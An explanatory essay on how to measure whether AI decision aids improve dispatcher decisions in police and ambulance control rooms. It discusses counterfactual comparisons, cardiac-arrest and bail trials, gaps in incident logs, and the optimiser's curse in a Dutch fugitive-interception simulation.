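# Measuring whether AI decision aids help control rooms that cannot replay their decisions

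## The decision aid, the dispatcher and the missing comparison

A control room is where a police force or an ambulance service turns calls for help into instructions to crews on the road. A call-taker answers the caller and types what the caller reports into the dispatch system. A dispatcher reads the entry and decides which crews go where, though in some rooms one person does both jobs. The crew, or street team, gets its instructions by radio or on a screen in the vehicle.

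Developers now offer these control rooms decision aids, software that advises dispatchers while they are making a decision. The software gives a score, an alert or a recommended action, and the dispatcher decides what to do. Some aids analyse the audio of emergency calls and flag probable cardiac arrests. Others rank patients waiting for the same ambulance, or suggest where to post police cars to intercept a fleeing suspect.

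To know whether an aid helps, we would need to compare the decisions dispatchers make with the software to those the same dispatchers would have made without it in the same incidents, but they never make that second set of decisions.

### One robbery, two possible decisions

In an invented case, a woman calls at 21:04 to report that a man has robbed a jeweller's and driven off in a grey van. The call-taker enters the type of crime, the address and a description of the man. Dutch control rooms gather this sort of information, according to the Delft thesis *Police Strategies for Fugitive Interception*. The dispatcher has four cars. The first goes to the shop to make sure the people there are safe, and the other three are free to look for the van.

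The control room has a few minutes at most to decide where to send the cars, writes van Droffelaar (2025) in *Simulation-optimization for fugitive interception*, a dissertation on this problem. Paoletti (2022) interviewed police practitioners for *The role of DSSs in decision-making processes characterized by time pressure* and reports that Dutch dispatchers make this choice from experience and intuition. On her own, the dispatcher in the example would send one of the three cars to the ring-road junction. But her control room has an aid that simulates the routes the van might take, and at 21:05 it marks a bridge further south. She sends the car to the bridge.

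The aid works from whatever the call-taker typed, so it depends on that entry being right. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians in the United States, and 19 had come to expect information to degrade between the caller and the crew. One of the 25 had walked into calls labelled as abdominal pain and found a patient in full cardiac arrest. An entry that wrong misleads both the software and the dispatcher. The outcome also depends on the crew, who must hear the instruction correctly and be willing to act on it. Paoletti notes that Dutch street officers usually have more experience than the dispatcher and some idea of their own about where to stand.

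Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let D(0) be the unaided decision, that is, what the dispatcher would have decided in this incident without the aid. Let D(1) be the aided decision, the one she makes with the advice in front of her. And let Y(d) be the outcome that follows if the room carries out decision d, with 1 for an arrest and 0 for an escape. In the robbery D(0) is the junction and D(1) is the bridge. The effect of the aid on this one incident is Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)). It equals 1 if the car at the bridge catches the man and a car at the junction would have missed him, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both positions would have succeeded or both would have failed. The effect of the aid as a whole is the average over incidents:

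$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(D(1)) - Y(D(0))\,\right]$$

The symbols come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which developed them for judges deciding on bail.

For any given incident, control room staff see only one of the two outcomes they need to compare. Suppose the crew at the bridge makes the arrest at 21:16. The dispatcher's own plan might still have ended the chase sooner, because the van may have passed the junction on its way. If the van never reaches the bridge, the dispatcher's plan might also have failed, because the van may never have gone near the junction either.

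The comparison lacks both the choice the dispatcher would have made without the aid and the outcome of that choice. Once she has seen the bridge on her screen, she cannot reliably report what she would have chosen, but an evaluator could play the call and the radio traffic, if they were recorded, to a colleague who has not seen the advice. Recordings of the room cannot show the outcome, because no car stood at the junction. Even if a traffic camera showed the van going past, the evaluator would have to guess whether a crew there would have stopped it.

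An evaluator can still estimate the average effect by comparing a group of incidents handled with the aid to a group handled without it, which doesn't require knowing both outcomes for the same robbery. This works only if the groups are otherwise alike. If dispatchers consult the aid mainly when a case looks hopeless, the aided incidents will end worse than the rest even if the advice is good. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something other than the aid differs between the groups and also affects the result.

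### Dispatcher alone, dispatcher with the aid, aid alone

Research on these tools mostly reports how often the software is right. That figure describes the software acting alone, which is not how the control room uses it. If A is the action the aid recommends, Y(A) is what would happen if the room followed the advice every time. When the room leaves the decision to the dispatcher, the outcome is Y(D(1)), where D(1) is the dispatcher's decision with the aid and D(0) is the decision without it. The room's gain from the aid is Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)), and the accuracy of A affects this gain only through what the dispatcher does with the advice.

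In an experiment at Copenhagen's ambulance control room, a model detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts did not significantly improve their recognition. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that listens to emergency calls and estimates, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. Over some 169,000 calls, the model detected 85.0% of the confirmed cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, though the dispatchers had the alert on their screens in several hundred of those calls. When the researchers showed the alert in a random half of the flagged calls and suppressed it in the other half, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could plausibly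 be due to chance (p = 0.15). Dispatchers in both groups recognised the arrest about 1.7 minutes into the call, although the model had flagged it some 20 seconds earlier.

A more sensitive model can fail to improve its users' performance for two reasons. First, only calls that the model had flagged entered the trial, and dispatchers without the alert already recognised 304 of the 336 arrests in their group. In nine cases out of ten, then, the alert could at best speed up a conclusion the dispatcher would have reached anyway. Second, dispatchers did not always act on the alert, and those who saw it still missed 22 of 318 arrests.

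Blomberg and colleagues emphasise the dispatchers' failure to comply with the alerts. That seems partly right, but even full compliance could have raised recognition of cardiac arrests in these calls by no more than about ten percentage points. More than four in five alerts were false, so heeding every one would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a rise of 2.7%, to catch 54 more arrests. Given those figures, a dispatcher who discounts such an alert is not obviously unreasonable.

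The bail study produced the opposite ranking. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score and a recommendation in a random subset of hearings. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in roughly 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but left the rate of wrong decisions unchanged. A decision counted as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or released someone without it who would not have. The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how well it would have done, but the bounds showed that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

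The software alone was more sensitive than the humans in Copenhagen and less accurate than them in Wisconsin, but showing people its output did not measurably improve their decisions in either place. A courtroom is very different from a control room, and a judge has more time. But in both settings, a model's accuracy is not enough to show that it helps, because that also depends on how the person using it responds to its output.

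### From changed decisions to changed results

If the aid leaves a decision as it was, and nothing else about the incident changes, then D(1) = D(0) and the effect on that incident is zero. The average effect therefore comes entirely from the incidents in which the aid changes the decision:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{share of decisions changed}) \times (\text{average gain in those incidents})$$

If the aid changes 20% of decisions and raises the success rate in those incidents by 10 percentage points, the overall success rate rises by 0.20 × 10 = 2 points. In a year with 1,000 incidents and a 40% success rate without the aid, the aid would change 200 decisions. Arrests in those incidents would rise from 80 to 100, and total arrests from 400 to 420.

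A difference of two percentage points is so small that a trial with the conventional settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need about 9,500 incidents in each group to tell 42% from 40%. The difference is also a net figure. Twenty extra arrests may mean that the new decisions gained 20 and lost none, or that they gained 50 and lost 30, so we cannot tell from the total whether the aid is harmless or does damage in a particular kind of case.

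The share of decisions that match the advice is often the easiest number to get, but it doesn't measure how many decisions the advice changed. In Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the recommendation in about three quarters of the cases where it was shown, but most of those decisions would have matched it anyway.

In a control room, the timing of a decision matters as well as the choice of place or patient discussed so far, and an aid can change the timing without changing the choice. If the software marks the same junction that the dispatcher had in mind, she may stop hesitating and send the car thirty seconds earlier. A Swedish trial gives a hint that such effects are real. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) found a median of 96 seconds from a patient's entry into the trial to the dispatch of the ambulance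 when dispatchers saw risk scores for waiting patients, against 202 seconds when they did not. An aid can also delay dispatch if the dispatcher waits for a slow calculation or stops to question the result.

The simplest fix is to let d stand for both the action and its timing, as in "car 3 to the junction at 21:05:30". The definition of the effect stays the same, but incidents where the choice didn't change can now contribute to it. If faster dispatch raised success by one percentage point in those incidents, which make up 80% of the total, the overall effect would rise by 0.8 points, from 2 to 2.8.

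The repair also restores an assumption that Ben-Michael and colleagues need, that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. It does not restore their assumption that showing the advice in one case does not affect other cases, because incidents compete for cars in a way that arrestees do not compete for a judge's signature. A car that waits at the bridge until 21:16 cannot answer a burglary call at 21:10, and an evaluator who scores only the robbery will miss the effect on the burglary call.

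### Process measures and outcome measures

Evaluators can judge a decision aid by process or outcome measures. Process measures record how the control room worked, such as how long the dispatcher took, which unit she sent and whether she recognised the cardiac arrest. Outcome measures record what happened to the people concerned, such as whether the police caught the suspect or whether the patient lived. Paoletti, for example, judged the Dutch interception aid by how long dispatchers need to reach a decision and how long they need to explain it to the officers on the street. Van Droffelaar sees the purpose of the same kind of aid as increasing red-handed arrests, which make up 85% of all arrests in the Netherlands and spare the police a long investigation.

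Process measures are available for every incident, are close to what the aid can influence, and need far fewer cases than the two-point difference above. But they are only proxies for outcomes. Decision time, for example, improves if a dispatcher decides twice as fast but sends cars to the wrong bridge. Measuring outcomes directly avoids this problem but adds noise, because traffic, the crew's driving and the suspect's nerves can all affect what happens between the instruction and the arrest.

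Some measures fall between the dispatcher's judgement and the patient's outcome. Recognition of cardiac arrest, the main measure in Copenhagen, reflects the dispatcher's judgement, but a later diagnosis determines whether she was right. Recognition matters because instructions to start chest compressions depend on it. Still, a trial that improved recognition would not by itself show that more patients survived, and evaluators should not present results on one kind of measure as if they were results on the other.

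### How rarely anyone has tested dispatch tools prospectively

In a prospective test, researchers decide in advance what they will measure, then collect that data as live incidents come in. The alternative is to run the software on stored data, which can show how accurate the aid is by itself but not what a dispatcher would do with it.

Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, searched for studies from 2013 to 2024 on AI in ambulance and other out-of-hospital care and found 236, of which 32 concerned dispatch. Few of the 32 were prospective, and the reviewers single out one randomised trial, on recognising cardiac arrest. Fewer than 15% of all 236 publications reported a working deployment, and fewer than 5% described sustained use together with an evaluation.

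The same review credits dispatch tools with cutting response times by up to 10–20%, but that figure deserves caution. In their discussion, Miles and colleagues describe such reductions as projections from the dispatch models, and they add that few of the applications in the review had got beyond concepts and simulations. They also did not formally appraise the quality of the studies.

A narrower and more recent search found much the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covered January 2021 to August 2026 and accepted only full journal articles, which left 18 studies. Eleven of them built a model on past data and tested it only on data from the same source. Two were randomised trials, the Danish and Swedish ones.

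Both reviews cover ambulance services. By 2025, testing of the police interception software that van Droffelaar developed had gone as far as a comparison with three past cases, which the dissertation presents as a first step towards validation.

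## What is lost when nobody can replay an incident

The Dutch interception software was tested on only three past cases, partly because the police keep few records that could support more tests. Van Droffelaar worked from the force's incident logs, the time-stamped notes that staff type during an incident, and concluded that the way the police collect data is not suited to validating a model.

A control room that cannot replay an incident has no replayable record, meaning audio, video or a full data trace from which somebody could reconstruct a decision afterwards. An evaluator therefore cannot put the incident to a second dispatcher who has not seen the AI's advice, and has to work from typed notes and memory.

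### Unrecorded talk, unplayed recordings and missing debriefs

A control room may fail to replay an incident because nobody recorded the talk, because nobody listens to the recording, or because the dispatcher and the street team never hold a debrief, a joint review after the incident where they could put together what each of them knew. These failures have different remedies. Unrecorded talk cannot be recovered, but a room that never listens to its recordings could start tomorrow and, if it has kept the files, could review last year's incidents too. A late debrief is possible, but it relies on memories that have faded and that the outcome has probably coloured.

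Dutch dispatchers speak to street teams mainly by radio, and according to van Droffelaar's dissertation, the only source for this claim, the radio traffic is not recorded. The claim appears in a description of the dispatch system's data, so she may mean only that this system does not store the traffic. Either way, an evaluator who has only the system's data cannot review what was said over the radio.

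Police in Queensland, Australia, record their radio network, and their field commanders know this. Whitnall (2021), in *Capturing Real Time Decisions and Their Supporting Rationale in High-Risk Policing Environments*, interviewed nine of these commanders, and none described a process for going back over the recordings. Three mentioned debriefs, but by Whitnall's account none used them to review decisions. One officer's remarks don't quite fit that account, because he photographs his whiteboard map after an incident so that he can go over his decisions with colleagues. Still, the interviews are evidence that a force can record its radio traffic and have no routine for learning from it.

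Neither finding holds for control rooms in general. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a Welsh ambulance control room where each emergency call leaves an audio log and a written sequence of events. In the United States, work on *Sim911* (2024), a simulator for training 911 staff with a language model, used archived transcripts of real calls to build training material, but not to review dispatchers' decisions.

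Even a complete archive of calls may not capture the decision. In the Welsh room, a clinician and an allocator sit side by side through twelve-hour shifts, watching a list of nearly 2,000 calls a day for the fifteen or so that need a critical-care team. Wilson and colleagues found that talk between these two made up most of the interactions they observed, and much of it was unprompted updates. The researchers took notes with pen and paper. A recording of the telephone line would not have included anything the pair said to each other between calls.

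### What the Dutch dispatch system keeps

Dutch police, fire and ambulance dispatchers all use the same software, the Geïntegreerd Meldkamer Systeem (integrated control-room system), or GMS. Staff give each incident a class, such as burglary or resuscitation, and type whatever seems relevant into a free-text notepad (*kladblok*). The system timestamps each entry. Van Droffelaar obtained the notepad text of incidents that staff had labelled as chases.

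For many of the incidents, the text records only some of the positions to which the dispatcher sent cars, or none. She calls this very common, especially under high time pressure, which she says most of the incidents involved. The dataset also left out the cars' locations when the report came in, so she assumed that each car had started from the place where the control room later posted it. That assumption is tolerable when the police have plenty of warning, but it would not be in the jeweller's robbery, because whether a car can reach the bridge before the van depends on where the car is at 21:05.

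To find usable cases, she dropped every incident that lasted less than fifteen minutes or had fewer than three entries, then picked by hand from those with well-documented positions. Each step makes sense for her purpose but removes fast and confused incidents. The three she chose were raids on cash machines in Germany, which gave the Dutch police ample time to post cars before the suspects crossed the border. We can learn little from such cases about how an aid would do when the dispatcher has ninety seconds.

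To get access, Van Droffelaar also needed a security clearance and approval from the Ministry of Justice and Security, and she used only cases more than three years old to avoid affecting police operations. Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn about debriefs. *Police Strategies for Fugitive Interception* draws on interviews with Dutch officers, who may well have said whether dispatchers and street teams review their chases together, but the public version leaves out the interview summaries.

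That thesis reports that the police do not gather data in a form that would let anyone compare interception strategies. Individual officers also develop their own strategies. Paoletti faced the same lack of data when she built her simulation of the Dutch interception aid. Too little was known about how fugitives behave and where dispatchers usually send cars, so she left the chase out of the model and could not test whether the aid led to better decisions.

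The problem extends beyond interception. In *Re-evaluating Reactive Policing*, Verlaan (2025) observes that researchers usually test a new police strategy against business as usual, which they define and examine poorly. He counts an average of 38 experimental or quasi-experimental studies for each of the main proactive strategies, such as extra patrols in high-crime areas, and virtually none for reactive work such as rapid response to calls. A dispatcher's unaided decision is part of business as usual. If nobody has described how dispatchers normally place their cars, an evaluator has no baseline to compare the aid with.

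### Escape routes that the police know because they made an arrest

Records of where suspects went are also biased. Both van Droffelaar and *Police Strategies for Fugitive Interception* point out that the police have information about escapes only where they caught the suspect. This is survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed some filter as if they were all the cases. The dispatch log may still contain the failures. In one of van Droffelaar's three cases, nobody sighted the suspects, so the log records the police deployment but not the route.

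Suppose 100 suspects flee by car, 50 along the motorway and 50 by back roads. The police mostly watch the motorway, and they catch 30 of the drivers there and 5 of those on the back roads. They learn only the routes of the drivers they catch, so 30 of the 35 known routes, or 86%, follow the motorway. An aid built from these routes will recommend watching the motorway. If an evaluator checks that advice against the same 35 routes, the aid will seem to cover 86% of escapes when it covers half. Van Droffelaar simulated escape routes instead of learning them from arrests, which avoids this bias but leaves her with little to check the simulation against.

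The routes also go out of date. Criminals change their tactics once the police catch on, so old cases misrepresent new ones, a problem that van Droffelaar calls historical bias. The three-year rule protects current operations, but it worsens this bias by restricting the evaluator to the cases most likely to be obsolete.

### Nine police commanders in Queensland

Whitnall, who had spent more than 35 years in the Queensland police, began with the inquest into the 2014 siege of the Lindt Café in Sydney. Lawyers for the families of the dead criticised the police commanders' record-keeping because the logs and personal notes contained almost none of the reasoning behind their decisions. Under questioning, the commanders agreed that their notes gave a very limited picture.

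His nine interviewees had all served as district duty officers, who take charge in the first phase of a siege or similar emergency. They were not dispatchers, but their work is comparable in one respect, because they often begin by commanding over the radio from where they cannot see the scene. Five held the post permanently and had more than five years in it. The other four had filled it temporarily, for two years or less. Each talked through an incident they had chosen.

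All nine officers found it extremely difficult to record decisions and reasons under time pressure. In the first minutes, they usually used the radio as a recorder. One officer said he deliberately briefs his crews on air so that the tape will include his account of the situation. But the tape captures little beyond the order and the time. "You would just know the end decision that was made," another officer said. Commanders never broadcast the options they considered and rejected.

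The alternatives had weaknesses too. Six officers mentioned using a scribe, usually a junior colleague who keeps a log at the commander's side. One said the log generally captures his decisions but not his reasons, and another knew of cases abroad where the scribe's notes misrepresented the commander's thinking. Experienced officers made more elaborate plans than the others but did not keep better records.

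The officers were divided over body-worn cameras. The less experienced ones let them run from start to finish, while some of the permanent officers worried about recording police tactics and frank arguments over what to do. One said some colleagues want the cameras off during briefings and debriefs, the conversations an evaluator would most like to hear. The reasons for not replaying calls that emerge from the interviews are time pressure and this reluctance to record tactics. The interviews do not show whether privacy law, or the hours that listening would take, also discourages control rooms from doing so.

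After an incident, the officers wrote a short summary for their superiors, including after one siege that lasted nearly two hours. One officer saw no point in taking further notes once the police had made an arrest, since the tapes would be there if anyone asked. That is reasonable if recordings are meant for defending decisions at an inquest, but none of the nine incidents had led to an inquest.

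The study is based on interviews with nine volunteers from one force, conducted by a long-serving member of that force, so we cannot tell from it how common any of this is. The volunteers were also describing their own practice from memory. For control rooms, the study's value is the narrower point that radio recordings preserve what a commander ordered but not why.

### Five facts about one robbery

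In the jeweller's robbery described earlier, the dispatcher might ignore the advice on her screen to send the car to the bridge, send it to the ring-road junction instead, and lose the van. To learn from the case, an evaluator would need five facts: what the dispatcher knew, when she knew it, what she decided, whether the order reached the crew, and why she rejected the advice.

The log has only the call-taker's typed entry. Audio of the call would give the caller's own words, and comparing them with the entry would show what the call-taker left out or got wrong. A debrief could add what the dispatcher knew but nobody said, which matters because, as van Droffelaar notes, real deployments also reflect extra information about the suspects and experience of similar crimes. Arrest reports, which this case lacks, are a misleading substitute. They describe the suspect and the vehicle as they turned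 out to be, so an evaluator who reads that the van was white may fault the dispatcher for looking for a grey one.

Timing determines whether the advice could have influenced the dispatcher's order. If she ordered the car to the junction at 21:04:50 and the software's suggestion of the bridge appeared on her screen at 21:05:00, she gave the order unaided, but she had the advice when she left the order in place. A radio recording would settle the sequence to the second. A time stamp in the log shows only when she typed the entry, and a dispatcher who is busy talking types later, so an entry from 21:07 may contain something she had known for two minutes. Other records can help narrow down the timing. The software can store when it displayed its advice, and vehicle positions show when the car changed direction, which must be after the order. But if the order and the advice were ten seconds apart,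 these records may not show which came first.

Vehicle positions are the best substitute for audio as a record of the decision itself. Where staff have not typed in the positions, a satellite trace of each car would show where it went and how long it stayed there. The trace would not show whether the crew acted on the dispatcher's order or on their own initiative, or whether the dispatcher held a car back for other calls or forgot it.

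When nobody can replay an incident, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether the crew received an order. On a recording, the evaluator would hear them repeat it, query it or fail to answer, and in a debrief the crew could explain that they had gone to a different junction by mistake. The log entry is the same whether the crew carried out the order or never heard it. If the car never went to the junction, its location trace shows that something went wrong, but not whether the crew missed the message, disagreed with it or stopped for something else. An officer's body-worn camera may have picked up the radio and the conversation in the car, if it was running. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the crew received the order could blame the ordered position for the outcome even though no car went there.

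The hardest fact to recover is why the dispatcher rejected the advice, and logs and vehicle positions help little with this. She may have known that roadworks had closed the bridge, distrusted the software, or never looked at it. A recording of the room might reveal which, but only if she discussed the choice aloud. The British security research centre CREST describes a study in which researchers coded what police officers said during a live hostage-negotiation exercise and identified different strategies for coping with uncertainty.

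A debrief would let the evaluator ask her for her reasons, but her answer may be partly a reconstruction. Research that Whitnall reviews suggests that experienced commanders recognise a situation and act on it with little conscious deliberation, which makes their reasons hard to put into words even when they are willing to. Two of his interviewees, both trained as negotiators, partly solved this by stepping away when time allowed and dictating their reasons into a voice recorder. Reasons also become harder to recall over time. Van Droffelaar could not tell whether an overly simple model or an overly narrow police strategy explained the difference between her model's positions and the real ones, and she recommends interviewing dispatchers about past or fictional cases. If the three-year rule also applied to those interviews, fictional cases would be the better choice, because few people can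 say why they sent a car to one junction rather than another three years earlier.

An evaluator can estimate an aid's average effect without knowing why dispatchers followed or ignored its advice. But a developer who wants to improve the software needs to know why, since the log looks the same whether a dispatcher rejected bad advice or misread good advice.

### How uneven logging distorts a success rate

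Gaps in the log also distort averages if staff record some kinds of incident less fully than others, which is called selective logging. Van Droffelaar remarks that positions go missing especially under time pressure, which suggests that Dutch chase records have this problem.

A hypothetical control room handles 100 chases a year. Half are calm, and 60% of those end in an arrest. The other half are urgent, and only 20% of those do. Staff log 80% of the calm chases and 20% of the urgent ones, whether or not they ended in an arrest.

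| | Incidents | Arrests | Logged incidents | Arrests in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Urgent | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 | 26 (52%) |

Suppose a control room's true success rate is 40%, but its incomplete log shows 52%. The room then installs an aid that stores every incident automatically but changes no decisions. The next year's log shows 40%, so the aid appears to have lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. Even if the aid had raised the true rate to 50%, the log would show a fall of two points.

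The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let ℓ be the probability that staff log an incident of a given kind and s the probability that an incident of that kind succeeds. As long as the result itself does not affect logging, then

$$\text{logged rate} - \text{true rate} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, s)}{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}$$

The numerator is the covariance, which measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together across incidents. In the example, the logging rates lie 0.3 above and below their average of 0.5, and the success rates lie 0.2 above and below 0.4. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the 12 points.

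The bias in a log depends on how unevenly staff record calm and urgent incidents, not on how few they record. If staff logged only one in ten of each kind, the evaluator's estimate of the success rate would be noisy but right on average. If they halved both of the original logging rates, to 40% and 10%, the error would still be 12 points. An evaluator who checks only what share of incidents the log covers will therefore miss the unevenness.

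An evaluator who can sort incidents by urgency can correct the overall rate. The log gives accurate rates within each group, 24 out of 40 (60%) for calm incidents and 2 out of 10 (20%) for urgent ones. Weighting these by the true shares, which are half each, gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. But this requires a count of all urgent incidents, including those that staff barely documented. A system like GMS might supply part of that count, since it gives every incident a class, but the class describes the type of incident rather than its urgency, and a chase can be calm or frantic.

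The remedy also fails if the result affects what staff write down. Suppose they log 5 of the 10 urgent chases that end in an arrest and 5 of the 40 that do not. They have still logged 20% of urgent incidents, but the success rate among these appears to be 50%, and the weighted total comes to 55% instead of 40%. This assumption seems more realistic for police work, because somebody has to write a report after an arrest but may not have to after an escape. Reweighting the log cannot correct the error, since nobody can tell from the log how many failures are missing. The evaluator would have to draw a random sample from all the calls that came in and find out how each one ended, which would take a few weeks of listening if the room keeps recordings and may be impossible if it does not.

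## Comparing the aid's advice with past deployments

An evaluator can run the software on incidents from before the control room had a decision aid and compare its advice with the positions in the log. Dispatchers handled those incidents unaided, so if the log is good enough, it supplies D(0), the unaided decision, which can no longer be observed once dispatchers start to see the advice.

Van Droffelaar compared the positions her software picked with those the control room had chosen in three raids on cash machines. In each case, the software's positions intercepted more simulated escape routes. But she scored both sets on the same simulated routes that the software had used to pick its positions, so the percentages are much weaker evidence than they seem.

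### Three raids from a database of chases

She began with the chases in GMS, where gaps in the records limited her choice throughout. She used a keyword filter to remove incidents where the suspect fled on foot, by bicycle or by scooter, because her model covers only cars. The filter also removed incidents that mentioned alcohol or intoxication, which the model does not represent, and those that involved children. She then dropped the very short and thinly documented incidents and read the rest to find chases in which the suspects used a single car throughout, staff had recorded the police positions well, and she could work out where the suspects were probably heading without using personal data or confidential police information.

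Cash-machine raids met these conditions. Dutch machines had become harder to break into, so Dutch gangs had turned to ramming or blowing up machines in Germany and Belgium and driving home in fast stolen cars. The press had covered this pattern, so she could describe it without revealing anything secret. She chose three raids with good records of where the police were and, if anyone had seen the suspects, where they were seen.

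### How the software picked its positions

She built the road map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, using the motorways, primary roads and secondary roads between the raids and the Netherlands. Her map had 78,034 nodes (the points where roads meet), 17,839 of them in the Netherlands.

She then simulated 1,000 escape routes for each raid, each ending at a random point in Amsterdam, Rotterdam or Utrecht. The simulated driver followed the shortest path but made a wrong turn at 2% of junctions on average, and after each mistake followed the shortest path from the new position.

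An optimiser searched for the police positions that would intercept as many of these routes as possible. A route counts as intercepted if it passes the position of a police car that can get there before the suspects. If P is a deployment, meaning a full set of positions, and z_r(P) is 1 when that deployment intercepts route r and 0 when it does not, the score is

$$S(P) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{r=1}^{1000} z_r(P)$$

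Because z_r can never exceed 1, a second car on the same route adds nothing to the score.

The optimiser could place cars at 9,995 nodes in the provinces of Overijssel, Gelderland, Noord-Brabant and Limburg, which lie along the eastern and southern borders. Nine cars can be assigned to that many nodes in about 10³⁶ ways, too many for any computer to try. Van Droffelaar used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate deployments, combines and randomly alters them, and retains those that score best. For each raid, she ran it five times from different random starts, with 100,000 candidates scored per run, and kept the best deployment. This method usually finds very good deployments but cannot prove that no better one exists.

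She assumed that each police car started from where the control room later posted it. This helps the dispatchers, since none of their cars can arrive late. But it also helps the software, because its cars start already spread across the likely routes, when in reality some may have had to come from much further away. It is unclear which effect is larger, though either would matter most in the third case, where the raid was closest to the border.

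### The scores for real and computed positions

| Raid | Cars sent | Routes intercepted, real positions | Routes intercepted, computed positions | Cars needed to match the best computed score | Routes intercepted by the best single car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 57.3% | 87.7% | 8 | 39.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 84.6% | 100% | 11 | 73.9% |
| 3 | 22 | about 94% | 100% | 7 | 85.4% |

The first raid took place in Rhineland-Palatinate, in south-west Germany. The simulated routes followed five main highways through Germany and fanned out after the border. The control room had clustered its nine cars in a few areas, while the software spread them over places where several routes converge. Five cars were enough to intercept 85.9% of the routes, so most of the software's advantage came from a few good positions.

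The other two raids were further north, in North Rhine-Westphalia, and most of the simulated routes from both entered the Netherlands near Nijmegen. For the second raid, the dispatchers placed five of their 16 cars along the most likely road and left other important roads into the country open. For the third, they covered almost the whole border with 22 cars and missed only two crossings that the simulated drivers used. Van Droffelaar thinks the last finding could be especially valuable to a control room because it shows that a simulation can expose gaps even in a good deployment.

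To find out how many fewer cars the software's deployments could use, she first set the optimiser to both maximise interceptions and minimise cars, but this search did not converge. She then took the deployments she already had, removed any car whose absence left the score unchanged, and tested every combination of the remaining cars. The smaller deployments are therefore subsets of larger ones. A search for five-car deployments from the start might have found better ones, so the table may understate the possible saving by her own scoring rule.

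### Why the computed positions were almost bound to win

The optimiser's task was to find the deployment with the highest score on these 1,000 routes. If P* is that deployment and the control room's deployment P₀ was among those it could have chosen, then

$$S(P^*) \ge S(P_0)$$

This holds for any set of routes, even one that looks nothing like the way criminals drive. The inequality is not quite guaranteed here, because the algorithm might miss the best deployment and the control room had posted some cars near Utrecht, outside the four provinces where the software could place cars. But it is so nearly guaranteed that the software's three wins are almost no evidence that its advice was better. Only the size of the gaps and their location on the map could be informative, and only if real suspects drive roughly as the simulated ones do.

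Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse, or the optimiser's curse. When someone picks the option that looks best among many, its estimated value tends to be too high. In the Dutch comparison, the estimate could be too high because the 1,000 routes happened to favour certain junctions, or because the simulator is wrong about where people drive.

Chance probably plays a small part. With 1,000 routes, a share of 87.7% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so even an optimiser that gained several standard errors by exploiting chance could hardly produce the 30-point gap in the first case. The bias from reusing data also varies widely between problems. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measured how much an allocation rule's estimated value rises when researchers evaluate it on the data they used to optimise it. The estimate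 was 6.9% too high on one dataset and 23.6% too high on another, but showed no upward bias on two more.

An error in the simulator is more worrying, because more routes would not remove it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) showed this for software that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built an artificial world in which no assignment could do better than a random one, then applied a published method that estimates employment with a model and scores the new assignments with the same kind of model. The method estimated a gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, all but two used this kind of evaluation.

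Bastani and colleagues studied models fitted to data, whereas van Droffelaar built her simulator from assumptions about how people flee, but the same mechanism applies. She found a slip road that the OpenStreetMap data mistakenly left unconnected to its motorway. An error like that could divert hundreds of simulated drivers through a neighbouring junction. The optimiser would then post a car at that junction, and the score would include interceptions that could never happen on the real road.

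She anticipated one version of the problem and kept the western provinces off limits. Otherwise the optimiser would have posted cars at the ends of the simulated routes, which were there only because she had chosen those three cities as destinations. This was sensible, but it deals with only one of the simulator's assumptions. The simulated suspects still never take a minor road or head for Eindhoven or a farm in Limburg, so a score of 100% applies only to the kinds of route she simulated.

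A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let q be the share of real raiders who drive as the simulator predicts. Against them, the software's positions in the first case do 30.4 points better than the dispatchers' positions. Against everyone else, suppose the dispatchers' positions do d points better. The software's true advantage is then

$$30.4\,q - (1-q)\,d$$

If the simulator is right about half the raiders, the advantage vanishes when d reaches 30.4 points. If it is right about 70% of them, the advantage vanishes only when d reaches about 71 points, which is hard to imagine. The comparison gives no estimate of q.

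### What the dispatchers knew and the simulator did not

The dispatchers had information and experience that the simulator lacked, so they may well have been better at predicting where some of these suspects would go. If the police in the first case had reason to think the car was heading for one town, they would have been right to cluster their cars around the roads to it, but a score that spreads the suspects over three cities would have penalised them. Clustering could equally be a bad habit, especially if the gangs had changed their routes since the last raid, and we cannot tell which it was from the map of positions.

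Van Droffelaar's choice of cases probably also favoured the simulator. She needed raids whose destination an outsider could work out, and a simple model is most likely to be right about those. The long warning may have had the opposite effect by giving dispatchers time to think, which would leave less room for software to improve on their decisions.

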